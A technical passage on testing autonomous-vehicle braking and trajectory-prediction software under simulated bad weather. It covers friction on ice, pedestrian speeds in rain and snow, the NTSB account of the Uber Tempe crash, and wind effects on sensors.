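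Wheel slip doesn't affect a closing speed measured by radar, but it can distort the estimate of how a pedestrian is moving, because software often calculates that by subtracting the car's own speed from the closing speed. If the true closing speed is 10 m/s and the wheel reading is 11.1 m/s, a pedestrian who is standing still appears to be walking away at 1.1 m/s.

### How other sensors correct the speed

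An inertial sensor measures the car's acceleration without using the wheels, so its reading can be compared with the acceleration implied by the wheel speed. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car cannot accelerate at more than about 1 m/s². If the wheel speed jumps from 10 to 11.1 m/s in a fifth of a second, the implied acceleration is 5.5 m/s², so the wheel must be slipping. *Robust Odometry using Sensor Consensus Analysis* (2018) describes this comparison for trains, where the software then discards the slipping wheel's reading.

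The software can't rely on the inertial sensor for long, because it calculates speed by adding up the sensor's acceleration readings, and their errors add up too. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² becomes a speed error of 1 m/s after ten seconds. *A Robust Localization Solution for an Uncrewed Ground Vehicle* (2023) therefore gives the wheel speed readings less weight when they differ from the current speed estimate, but always enough to keep the inertial sensor's drift from dominating the estimate. *AMZ Driverless* estimates the wheel slip and uses it to correct the wheel speed.

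Small slips are harder to detect. The planetary rover paper treats slip as significant only above 30%, so a 10% slip would not count. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) reports a typical speed error of 0.25 m/s for a small-scale race car that combined wheel and inertial readings. The paper suggests wheel slip and inertial drift as causes and proposes adding a sensor that uses fixed points in the surroundings.

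Radar and lidar can measure the vehicle's own speed. The Doppler shift of a radar signal reflected from a parked car straight ahead gives this speed directly, because the vehicle is approaching the parked car at that speed. For a stationary object at an angle θ to the direction of travel, the software divides the measured speed by cos θ. Lidar software can compare successive scans. If the surroundings move 1 m closer in a tenth of a second, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. Possenti and colleagues note that some lidars measure the light's frequency shift instead of its travel time, and these can also measure speed directly. *Semantic-LiDAR-Inertial-Wheel Odometry Fusion for Robust Localization in Large-Scale Dynamic Environments* (2025) combines lidar, inertial and wheel readings, with an adaptive scaling model for the wheels.

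The tester should scale the wheel speeds before the software combines them with other readings, and only while the car accelerates or brakes. In a two-wheel-drive car, only the driven wheels spin during acceleration, but all four can slip during braking. If scaling the wheel speeds hardly changes the combined speed, the software is correcting for wheel slip.

### Friction and braking distance

The friction coefficient μ sets the strongest possible deceleration. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022), in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, derive μ = a/g for a car that brakes with all its tyres, where a is the deceleration and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass of the car cancels. A car travelling at speed v therefore needs a braking distance of

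v²/(2μg)

They give a friction coefficient of 0.80 ± 0.10 for dry roads and 0.20 or less for hard ice. The best available figures for ice below that limit come from a weaker source, *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients* on the personal website HPWizard, which lists 0.10 for a tyre at its best grip and 0.07 for a sliding tyre. *Multipliers for Various Surfaces May Surprise You* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022) gives a stopping distance on ice nine times that on dry asphalt, which also implies a coefficient of about 0.1.

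| Surface | μ | Braking distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, typical | 0.8 | 12 m |
| Dry road, low end of the range | 0.7 | 14 m |
| Soft ice on a salted road | 0.4 | 25 m |
| Hard-packed snow, or hard ice at its least slippery | 0.2 | 49 m |
| Ice, best grip | 0.1 | 98 m |
| Ice, locked wheels | 0.07 | 140 m |

Salt affects friction because a frozen salt solution is softer than pure ice. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola say friction is probably above 0.40 on 1 mm of frozen salt solution, while it may be below 0.20 on 1 mm of hard ice.

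The ratio of dry-road friction to ice friction depends on which coefficients the tester picks. It is 7 for coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1, but 4 for 0.8 and 0.2. Measurements also vary with the tyre, speed and device. Zein (2009), in *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing*, reports differences of about 5% between two consecutive measurements of the same surface with the same device. It therefore makes sense to test several friction values, including the lowest the vehicle might meet.

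### Shrinking the distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 80 m away. The braking classifier's score is −6.7, so the car doesn't brake. On a dry road with a μ of 0.7, this is reasonable because the car needs 21 m to stop, 7 m during a half-second reaction time and 14 m while braking. On ice with a μ of 0.1, it needs 105 m, so it should already be braking. The readings are correct in both cases but the right decision changes, so this is a concept shift.

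The tester can represent ice by reducing the distance input. The car needs five times as much road to stop on ice, so 80 m of ice is roughly equivalent to 16 m of dry road. At 16 m, the score is 6.1 and the classifier's output is to brake.

One factor cannot represent the ice at every speed, however. For a reaction time t, a dry-road coefficient μ₁ and a slippery-road coefficient μ₂, the factor is

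s = (t + v/(2μ₁g)) / (t + v/(2μ₂g))

Reaction time adds the same distance on both surfaces, so it lowers the ratio below 7. Its effect is strongest at low speed, where braking makes up less of the total distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, ice | Ratio | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 m | 19 m | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 105 m | 5.0 | 0.20 |
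| 100 km/h | 70 m | 407 m | 5.8 | 0.17 |

A scale factor also increases the classifier's safety margin. At 50 km/h, the classifier brakes for anyone nearer than 47 m, which leaves 26 m to spare on a dry road. On ice, with a factor of 0.2, it would brake for anyone nearer than 234 m, which leaves 129 m to spare.

Subtracting the extra braking distance avoids this. The extra distance is

v²/(2g) · (1/μ₂ − 1/μ₁)

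or 84 m at 50 km/h. The reaction time cancels, and the classifier then brakes at 131 m with the same 26 m to spare as on a dry road. The result can be negative, as it is for the pedestrian at 80 m, in which case the tester should set the distance to zero. Subtraction is probably the better choice for the braking classifier, because at a given speed the ice adds a fixed length of road.

### Why the old labels teach the wrong lesson

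Without either adjustment, the braking classifier brakes far too late on ice. At 50 km/h, it reacts when the pedestrian is 47 m away, and the car is still travelling at about 39 km/h when it hits the pedestrian. With the same half-second reaction time, the classifier brakes early enough at speeds up to about 130 km/h on a dry road, but only up to about 23 km/h on ice.

Production systems can have the same weakness. Current automatic emergency braking assumes the friction of a dry road to avoid false alarms, according to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026).

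An engineer might try to fix the classifier by multiplying the training distances by 0.2 and retraining it with the old labels. That would make it worse. The pedestrian at 80 m had the label "do not brake", so the classifier would learn not to brake for someone 16 m away at 50 km/h. If the engineer scaled every example this way, the rule that fits the data would change from 0.6v − 0.2d + 1 to

z = 0.6v − d + 1

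At 50 km/h, this classifier waits until the pedestrian is 9 m away. Even a dry road requires 14 m for braking alone.

The original label is correct only when the scaling factor represents a sensor error. On ice, the factor represents a loss of grip, so the engineer has to work out a new label from the stopping distance.

Besides new labels, the classifier needs a friction estimate as a third feature, because the same distance and speed can be labeled "brake" on ice and "do not brake" on a dry road.

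### Estimating friction from the tyres

The most direct way to measure friction is to brake hard and record the deceleration, but a vehicle can't do this every few seconds in traffic. In gentle driving, tyres behave similarly on many surfaces. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that friction is hard to observe until a tyre nears the limit of its grip.

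Ojala's method therefore works on a recording after the drive. It keeps only the moments of high slip, calculates the friction at those moments, and fits a continuous curve along the route. Other vehicles could then use this curve as a friction map. In a simulation, the average error was 0.050, compared with 0.103 to 0.288 for methods that estimate friction while driving. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to make the friction observable, so Ojala expects larger errors in natural driving.

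An error of 0.05 in the estimated friction coefficient greatly changes the calculated braking distance on ice. If the true coefficient is 0.7, estimates of 0.65 and 0.75 give braking distances of 15 m and 13 m at 50 km/h. If the true coefficient is 0.1, estimates of 0.05 and 0.15 give 197 m and 66 m. The tester should add errors to the friction estimate instead of scaling it, and focus mainly on low values.

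Hariharan and colleagues tried to detect slippery roads during steady driving. They collected about 20 hours of data on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, using an electric car with winter tyres. One model used four features, including the ratio of driven to undriven wheel speeds, and correctly identified 98% of samples from dry or damp roads and 92% from snow or ice. A neural network correctly identified 98.85% and 89%, respectively.

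These results are probably optimistic. The samples overlapped in time, so nearly identical ones could end up in both the training and test data, as Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out wet roads and slush. Their software smooths its output, which delays detection by about three seconds, or 42 m of travel at 50 km/h.

### Looking at the road ahead

Tyre-based methods detect a slippery patch only once the car is on it, but a camera can detect it earlier. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) uses a camera's surface classification as a first guess at the friction, then refines that guess using the car's motion.

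Reported accuracies for classifying road conditions from camera images are often high but vary between datasets. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites one earlier classifier that correctly identified 75% of snow images and 95% of images without snow, and another study that reached at least 97% accuracy for dry, snowy, and wet or slushy roads. *Road Snow Coverage Estimation Using Camera and Weather Infrastructure Sensor Inputs* reports 98.8% accuracy for three levels of snow cover, but all the images came from five stretches of road in Kalamazoo, Michigan.

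Snow cover is also an imperfect measure of friction. Packed snow and fresh snow can look alike, and a salted layer of ice can have more than twice the friction of an unsalted one. Engineers need measured friction values to train a model that predicts friction, but Hjort, Bruzelius and Kharrazi note in *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values* that such data are sparse for natural conditions.

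Vehicles can also use sound to identify the road surface. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) cites a system that classifies surfaces, including slippery ones, from onboard microphones with up to 98% accuracy.

Lidar can also help, because a wet road deflects more of each pulse away from the sensor than a dry one. Zhang et al. (2022), in *Near-infrared LED system to recognize road surface conditions for autonomous vehicles*, describe an experiment in which the return was weaker from a wet surface than from a dry one and undetectable from an icy one. The lidar was at a fixed distance, though, and on the road the strength of the return also changes with distance.

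Not all recordings fit this pattern. *Classification Method of Road Surface Condition and Type with LiDAR* (2023) reports that some wet-road samples had high reflectivity, and *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that snow returned a stronger signal than bare road in Finland. Rough snow scatters light in all directions, while smooth ice reflects it away from the sensor, so a winter road can appear brighter or darker than a dry one. Scaling lidar strength by a single "icy road" factor would therefore be wrong for one of these surfaces.

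### Black ice

Black ice is thin and transparent, so it looks almost the same as bare or wet asphalt. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola report that just 30 µm of ice, less than the width of a typical human hair, can reduce friction dramatically. A camera records the asphalt beneath the ice, and a weak lidar return could equally come from water.

Infrared light can distinguish water from ice because they absorb different wavelengths. Laser Focus World's *ROAD MONITORING* describes a sensor that uses several wavelengths around 1.4 µm to tell apart water, frost, snow, slush and black ice. The sensor can detect a layer 30 µm thick, but the amount of ice alone doesn't determine how slippery the road is.

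Road-weather stations measure road temperature, humidity, water depth and salt concentration, which together indicate where ice could form. Zein notes that each station covers only one location, so it can miss a frozen patch in the shade of a bridge. Temperature alone also isn't enough to tell whether a road is slippery. On a test drive at about −6 °C, Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola found slippery wheel tracks on one Finnish highway but not on another.

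The published accuracies are a poor guide to how often vehicles miss black ice. Hariharan and colleagues put snow and ice in the same class, so their accuracy on ice alone could be much lower than the reported 92%. If a vehicle uses a friction estimate, the tester can simulate a missed patch of ice by leaving the estimate at 0.7 and calculating the correct decision with a friction of 0.1. To simulate late detection, the tester can lower the estimate three seconds after the car reaches the ice.

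## Representing erratic pedestrians and wind

Erratic pedestrians and wind both affect motion, so the features to disturb are speed, heading and position over a series of frames. Scaling these features can represent a pedestrian walking more slowly, as people do in rain, but not one stopping halfway across the road or a branch blowing into the lane.

### An accurate track and a wrong prediction

A track is the series of positions that the software records for one object. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s and stops just before reaching it. The sensors measure every position correctly, but the prediction stage wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking. Adding noise to the positions would therefore test the wrong part of the system. This change in behaviour is a concept shift, because the same past track now leads to a different future.

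*All Weather Perception* (Radecki, Campbell and Matzen, 2016) describes a tracker that treats a pedestrian's acceleration as random and equally likely in any direction, whereas cars, buses and bicycles can change only their speed and heading. Random acceleration averages to zero, so the tracker still predicts that the pedestrian will keep the same velocity. The table shows the error in that prediction for a pedestrian who has been walking at 1.4 m/s.

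| What the pedestrian does next | Error after 1 s | Error after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking | 0 m | 0 m |
| Stops | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| Starts running at 3 m/s | 1.6 m | 3.2 m |
| Turns back at the same speed | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |

A traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, so an error of this size can change whether the software predicts that the pedestrian will be in the car's path.

A pedestrian who walks at a steady 1 m/s because of rain would produce no error, since the tracker measures the lower speed and projects it forward. Multiplying walking speed by a constant is therefore a weak test of this kind of predictor. It is more useful for testing software that has learned typical walking speeds or that infers pedestrians' intentions from their speed.

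### Walking speed in rain

Shi, Tam and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Rainfall Intensity on Pedestrian Speed-Flow Relationships*, measured walking speed under sprinklers at an outdoor laboratory in Hong Kong. More than 120 people in windbreakers, some with umbrellas, walked across a marked area in dry conditions and in rain of up to 30 mm/h. For people with nobody in their way, the fitted speed in metres per minute at a rain rate I, in mm/h, is

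V = e^(4.1817 · I^(−0.0147))

The curve rises without limit as the rain rate approaches zero, so it cannot be used to calculate the speed in dry conditions. The factors below instead use the 73.6 m/min that the team obtained for those conditions.

| Rain rate | Walking speed | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.23 m/s | 1 |
| 1 mm/h | 1.09 m/s | 0.89 |
| 4 mm/h | 1.00 m/s | 0.82 |
| 10 mm/h | 0.95 m/s | 0.77 |
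| 20 mm/h | 0.91 m/s | 0.74 |

Light rain accounts for much of the slowing. The first 1 mm/h cuts walking speed by 11%, and going from 10 to 20 mm/h cuts it by only another 3 percentage points. Shi and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction of 28% at 20 mm/h because they measure it from 75.6 m/min, the curve's value at 0.1 mm/h.

People who have agreed to walk through a sprinkler may not behave like people caught in a downpour, some of whom will run. The only field result that Shi and colleagues cite, from crosswalks in Taiwan, also shows people walking more slowly in rain, at 0.85 m/s compared with 1.22 m/s in dry weather, a factor of 0.70. These are averages, so a tester should also include people who speed up, using a factor above 1, although no measurement yet supports a specific value.

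### Walking speed on snow and ice

*The walking speed of pedestrians on various pavement surface conditions during winter* (2021) reports that, on flat ground, an average pedestrian takes about 1 minute longer per kilometre on the best surface winter maintenance can achieve than on bare pavement, and about 2 minutes longer on clean ice. If the speed on bare pavement is 1.4 m/s, a kilometre takes 11.9 minutes, so the walking-speed factors are 11.9/12.9 = 0.92 and 11.9/13.9 = 0.86. Starting from 1.22 m/s changes them by only about 0.01.

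Ice seems to slow people more when they are in a hurry. In *Gait Speed with Anti-Slip Devices on Icy Pedestrian Crossings*, Larsson, Berggård and colleagues (2019) had nine people walk a 10 m track in an ice rink with 19 kinds of spikes and other anti-slip devices. On bare ice, the drop in speed was statistically significant for only six of the devices at a comfortable pace, but for all 19 when participants walked as fast as they could. Their median top speed indoors was 1.92 m/s, and Larsson and colleagues counted 1.6 m/s or more as fast on ice, which gives a factor of 0.83. Nobody walked on the ice in ordinary shoes, so the factor for a hurrying pedestrian without spikes is probably lower.

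### Where to apply the speed factor

The braking classifier from the second section takes closing speed as an input, and when a pedestrian crosses at right angles, that speed comes almost entirely from the car. If a tester multiplied it by 0.74 to imitate rain, the original scene at 10 m/s and 30 m would change to "do not brake", because the decision flips once speed is scaled below 0.83. The scaled input would represent a car that had slowed to 7.4 m/s, with no change in how the pedestrian moves.

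The factor belongs on the pedestrian's own movement over the ground. If x(t) is the recorded position at time t, in coordinates fixed to the road, the slower walk is

x'(t) = x(s·t)

This replays the recorded walk in slow motion, so position, speed and heading stay consistent. Multiplying the coordinates instead would also move the pedestrian's starting point.

Slower walking can cause errors in software that infers pedestrians' intentions from their speed. *Research on a Pedestrian Crossing Intention Recognition Model* reports a mean speed of 4.27 km/h for pedestrians who kept walking and 2.22 km/h for those who were walking and then stopped. Rain of 20 mm/h would slow the first group to about 3.2 km/h, just below the midpoint between the two speeds. A classifier that used only speed, with its threshold at that midpoint, would then predict that the average pedestrian in the first group was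 going to stop, and the car might not slow down for them.

### Crossing gaps and jaywalking

A crossing gap is the time between a pedestrian's decision to step out and the next car's arrival. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports an average accepted gap of 3 to 7 seconds. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) is then 42 to 98 m away. At this speed, the braking classifier brakes for anyone nearer than 47 m, so a pedestrian who accepts a 3-second gap is within its braking range, but one who accepts 7 seconds is far outside it.

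Bad weather could lengthen or shorten the gap. According to the same survey, people judge vehicle speed poorly in bad weather and therefore cross more conservatively. But Li and Fernie (2010), in *Pedestrian behavior and safety on a two-stage crossing*, filmed an eight-lane road in Toronto and found that people crossed less safely in bad weather and more of them ignored the signals. Both findings can be right because they concern different behaviour. Someone may wait for a longer gap at an unmarked spot but refuse to wait in sleet for a light to change. Neither finding provides a basis for scaling the gap by a weather factor, so a tester should try both shorter and longer gaps.

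Slower walking matters even if pedestrians accept the same gap in traffic. Crossing a 3.5 m lane takes 2.9 seconds at the dry-weather walking speed in Hong Kong and 3.8 seconds in rain of 20 mm/h. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m during the extra second.

There is little evidence on jaywalking in bad weather. Li and Fernie filmed a single crossing, and they remark that little was known about how pedestrians react to weather. In a much larger study, *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues coded 20,995 crossings from over 1,000 hours of video at two intersections in Austin, Texas. Crossing against the signal or outside the crosswalk peaked late at night and around dawn, and runners did it more than walkers. Because jaywalking is defined by where and when people cross, the tester has to place pedestrians at spots and times that the recordings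 lack, and dark recordings are a sensible place to start.

### Stops, turns and falls

A constant factor keeps the shape of the recorded walk. If the pedestrian in the recording crosses without hesitating, every scaled copy does the same, only faster or slower. The tester has to edit the track to create anything else. For an event at time t₀:

- **A sudden stop** holds the position at x(t₀) from then on.
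- **A turn back** plays the track in reverse, so the position after t₀ is x(2t₀ − t).
- **A fall** holds the position and also changes the pedestrian's shape. In the reference camera's image, someone 30 m away who lies on the road, at a height of perhaps 0.4 m, is about 19 pixels tall instead of 80, and the detector may lose them.

Each edit can change the correct decision. The car needs to brake for a pedestrian who stops in the lane but may not need to for one who turns back, so the tester has to work out a new label from the edited positions.

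Falls on ice are frequent enough to include. For *Pedestrian Behaviors on Crosswalks at Intersections in Winter* (2002), Shintani, Hara and colleagues filmed crossings in Sapporo, Japan. On the worst day, when black ice covered level parts of the crossings, 207 of 4,336 pedestrians (4.8%) slipped or fell. That rate is not typical of a winter day. The survey recorded only 213 slips and falls over 20 days, so if both counts are right, nearly all of them happened on one day. Only 34 of the 213 were falls.

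People also tended to slip one after another at the same place. Simulating independent falls would miss this, so it makes more sense to mark an icy patch and raise the chance of falling there. Slope increases the chance further. When Shintani and colleagues had 13 healthy people in their twenties walk on an icy test ramp, none of the 52 walks with a sideways slope of 0 or 2% ended in a fall or an interruption, compared with 7 of 39 at 8%.

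In *Impact of Weather on Pedestrians' Slip Risk*, Hippi and Kangas (2022) compared weather records with commuting accidents in 16 Finnish cities over 14 winters. Snow on the ground more than tripled the risk of slipping. Their data consist of reported accidents, so the ratio can be used to scale a known rate of falls but not to find that rate.

### The Tempe crash second by second

The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had recorded her position for more than five seconds. The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her and predicted her path.

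| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Static |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Uber |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the Uber's path |
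| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the Uber's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not measure her velocity, so its first prediction after a change was usually that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted until the next observation, the software gave her a goal typical of that label, such as following the lane, without considering her actual movement across the road.

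The software could use an object's observed velocity to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously labelled the object as a pedestrian. It never gave Herzberg that label, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Correcting either of these faults might have been enough. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

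By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so even without the delay, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration allowed. The human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

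The braking classifier would have reacted earlier, because it ignores labels and predicted paths. At the Uber's speed of 20 m/s, it brakes for anyone nearer than 65 m, and the car came that close about 3.4 seconds before impact. Within Uber's limits, the car would have needed about 42 m to stop. But the classifier would also brake for everyone standing at the roadside.

A tester can check for the Tempe fault by switching the label at the times in the table while leaving every position in a recording unchanged. If the predicted path jumps, the software is losing information that the sensors delivered. Scaling distance or speed would not reveal this fault.

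Volvo's simulation of the same crash shows the limits of varying speed alone. It modelled how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have performed with ideal sensors. Volvo tried 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. She walked in a straight line at constant speed in every version, and in the 17 without a collision, the car slowed just enough for her to get out of the way. If she had frozen in front of the car, it could have hit her in some of those 17.

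### Trajectory predictors under shifted behaviour

Researchers have tested predictors under real shifts as well as edited ones. An early large example is the Shifts dataset, which researchers at the Russian company Yandex and several universities released in 2021. In its driving part, predictors are trained on dry-weather recordings from Moscow, then tested on other places and on rain and snow. Each predictor must also output an uncertainty estimate, so testers can check whether uncertainty rises with error. The benchmark is of limited use here because it scores the predicted paths of vehicles, and because the place changes together with the weather, so a larger error cannot be attributed to weather alone.

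Simulation can supply rare pedestrian behaviour. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that can run, step back, or abandon a crossing as the traffic changes, and that abandons crossings more often in denser traffic. As people do, it accepts the same time gap more readily in front of a faster car. A fixed gap threshold would not reproduce this pattern. At 3 seconds, a faster car is farther away, and people apparently judge partly by distance. But the model matches human data only in the general pattern, so it is better suited to generating varied tracks than to estimating how often people behave this way.

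A tester can measure how surprising an edited track is with a statistic that Radecki and colleagues use:

d² = ỹᵀS⁻¹ỹ

Here ỹ is the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and S describes the expected scatter in that difference. For a position in two dimensions, d² stays below 5.99 in 95% of cases if the tracker's assumptions hold. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian for half a second, during which the pedestrian stops, and the prediction ends up 0.7 m off. With an expected standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction, d² is (0.7/0.2)² ≈ 12.

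Radecki and colleagues explain that engineers also use such a bound to reject faulty measurements. In this example, a tracker with a 95% bound would reject a correct reading because the pedestrian moved unexpectedly. The tester should therefore check whether the software keeps readings taken after a sudden stop or turn.

### Gusts and vibrating sensor mounts

The sizes in the wind examples are assumptions, chosen to show which kind of distortion fits. The tester should replace them with values measured on the vehicle.

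A gust that turns a car by 1° at 14 m/s moves it 0.24 m off its line in one second. The same turn makes a pedestrian 30 m ahead appear to shift 0.52 m sideways. As with the pedestrian who stops, the sensors are accurate, but here the system wrongly predicts the car's own path. An offset represents this best. The tester should rotate and shift all objects together, since moving only the pedestrian would simulate a sidestep.

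The offset also has to change smoothly, because a gust lasts longer than one frame. A simple way to produce such a correlated time series is

o_next = a·o + √(1 − a²)·σ·ε

where o is the current offset, σ its typical size and ε a new random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant a is e^(−Δt/τ), with Δt the time between frames and τ roughly how long a gust lasts. At ten frames per second and a τ of 2 seconds, a is 0.95, so each offset is close to the last.

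Leaving out this correlation between frames can hide failures. Suppose an error flips the braking decision in 12% of frames, and the car releases its brakes only after three wrong frames in a row. The car would release its brakes in about 0.2% of three-frame sequences if the errors were independent, but in 12% if the same error lasted through all three frames.

Wind can also shake a sensor on its mount. For lidar and radar, the measured distance hardly changes, but a sideways turn of 0.5° shifts the measured position of an object at 30 m by 0.26 m and one at 60 m by 0.52 m. Multiplying the sideways position by a factor can't reproduce this shift for a pedestrian straight ahead, whose sideways position is zero. The tester should instead add a random angle to each frame and recalculate the positions.

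When a camera tilts up and down, the estimated distance to a pedestrian can be wrong, because some software calculates it from how far below the horizon the pedestrian's feet appear. The table shows the resulting error for a camera 1.5 m above a flat road.

| True distance | Reading, camera 0.5° too low | Factor | Reading, camera 0.5° too high | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 16.4 m | 1.10 | 13.8 m | 0.92 |
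| 30 m | 36.4 m | 1.21 | 25.5 m | 0.85 |
| 60 m | 92.2 m | 1.54 | 44.5 m | 0.74 |

At 10 m/s, the reading of 36.4 m exceeds the 35 m beyond which the braking classifier does not brake. The scaling factor depends on distance and reverses as the camera swings back, so the simulation should again disturb the camera angle. An inertial sensor fixed to the mount can measure the actual change in angle, though it will pick up bumps in the road as well as wind.

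### Branches, debris, snow and rain in the wind

Simulating moving branches and debris requires adding detections, because the good-weather recording contains no such objects to scale. The added detections also need to follow a realistic path. A branch that swings 0.5 m to each side every two seconds reaches a top speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace. A predictor that assumes the branch keeps moving at this speed for two seconds would place it 3.1 m away, possibly in the car's lane, although it never leaves the roadside.

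A plastic bag is harder still because it can drift in any direction. A tracker like that of Radecki and colleagues, which can tell objects apart by how they move, might well match the bag's motion more closely to a pedestrian than to a car or a bicycle. Uber's software treated every unknown object as static, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the vehicle's path. This rule keeps a car from braking for every bag at the roadside, but it also meant that the software ignored Herzberg's movement whenever it labeled her "other". The tester should therefore use the same software settings for windblown objects and crossing pedestrians, since a change that reduces false braking for windblown objects can delay braking for pedestrians.

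Blowing snow produces false returns like those of falling snow, but in bursts. The tester can simulate these bursts by multiplying the number of simulated flakes by a factor that rises and falls with the correlated series above. Gusts can be much stronger than the average wind. On the dry night of the Tempe crash, the nearest weather station reported a wind of 12 mph with gusts to 21 mph. The force on a stationary object grows with the square of the wind speed, so those gusts pushed about three times as hard as the average wind. The Ohio track tests, in which light blowing snow caused no trouble, provide little evidence about such bursts in lidar data.

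Simulating rain blown onto a lens requires the map of wet tiles described for raindrops, and wind changes how quickly the tiles fill. The number of drops that hit an upright, forward-facing lens is roughly proportional to the speed of the air towards it. For a car at 14 m/s, a headwind of 9 m/s multiplies this number by 1.6, and a tailwind of the same speed multiplies it by 0.36. Without wind, hardly any drops hit the lens of a stationary car, so wind matters most when a car is waiting at a crossing. The Michigan State results don't separate the effect of wind from that of rain, so they don't provide a factor for wind.

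## Deciding when scaling is enough and checking it against real weather

Multiplying a feature is the easiest way to imitate bad weather, but many of the effects described so far also needed offsets, extra points or edited tracks. The tester has to decide where between the sensor and the brakes to introduce the distortion, and then compare the result with recordings of real rain or snow.

### Six places to introduce the distortion

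A test covers only the software that comes after the distortion. If the tester scales the distance that enters the braking classifier, the test shows how the classifier reacts to a wrong distance, but not whether the detector would have found the pedestrian. Distorting the data earlier in the chain tests more of the software but requires more resources.

| Where | What the tester changes | Main cost | What the test leaves out |
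|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inputs | Numbers such as distance and closing speed | Almost none | Sensors and detector |
| Detected objects | Position, size and presence of each object | Examples of the real detector's errors | Sensors |
| Images, point clouds, radar scans | Pixels, points and echoes | A routine for each effect and sensor | Any effect without a routine |
| Driving simulator | A virtual world and its weather | Building the world and a model of every sensor | Differences between virtual and real data |
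| Weather chamber | Water or fog in a hall | The hall, and a short range | Natural rain and real traffic |
| Road | Nothing | Waiting for the weather, labelling the data | Events too rare or dangerous to stage |

The next frame of a recording is the same whether or not the vehicle brakes, so a tester who wants to know if late braking ends in a collision needs a simulator, or at least a calculation of the vehicle's motion.

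Full simulators have their own problems. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that artists build most virtual worlds by hand. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, started with two towns and 4.3 km of road. Simulated sensor data also differ statistically from real data, and if a vehicle has several kinds of sensor, their simulated data must agree with each other.

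### A decision model with features 3 to 18% off

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving*, studied errors in the input features of a decision model that chooses a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second in CARLA. The features include the distance, speed and heading of surrounding vehicles and the colour of the traffic light. Across normal conditions, rain, fog and night, they differed from the true values by 3 to 18%.

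They measured the share of driving time the vehicle spent less than 4 seconds from a collision at its current speed. They also tested a version of the model that uses only features from the current time step.

| Condition | Current features only | Current and past features |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Rain | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Fog | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Night | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Rain and fog increased the risky time several-fold, although the feature errors were moderate. Using past features reduced that time by about a third in rain but only by 15% in fog, possibly because errors last longer in fog, so the past features contain the same error as the current ones.

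The range of 3 to 18% can't serve directly as scale factors. It appears to come from detectors working in CARLA's simulated weather, and it mixes different kinds of error. For example, the 13% that Xia and colleagues give for traffic lights in rain is an error rate, not an amount by which to scale the light's color. If the range did describe distance errors, it could change whether the vehicle brakes. At 10 m/s and 30 m, a reading 3% too long lowers the braking classifier's score from 1 to 0.82, while one 18% too long lowers it to −0.08 and the vehicle does not brake.

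### Carrying a brightness change into the features

Some classifiers take their features from an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Darkening the image changes all these numbers, but not by a common factor. The tester can darken every image and run the encoder again, but this is slow for a large test.

Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*, found a shortcut while training a small wheeled robot to cross a university campus. Their encoder produces 4,096 features per image. For each image, they calculated how much each feature changes when every pixel becomes slightly brighter. If J is this rate of change and ξ the change in brightness, then

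new feature ≈ old feature + ξ·J

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the encoder as linear near the original image. They drew ξ from a series in which each value is close to the last, since brightness changes gradually. They also added a little independent noise to each feature in proportion to J. The approximation let an ordinary desktop computer generate more than 20,000 training steps per second.

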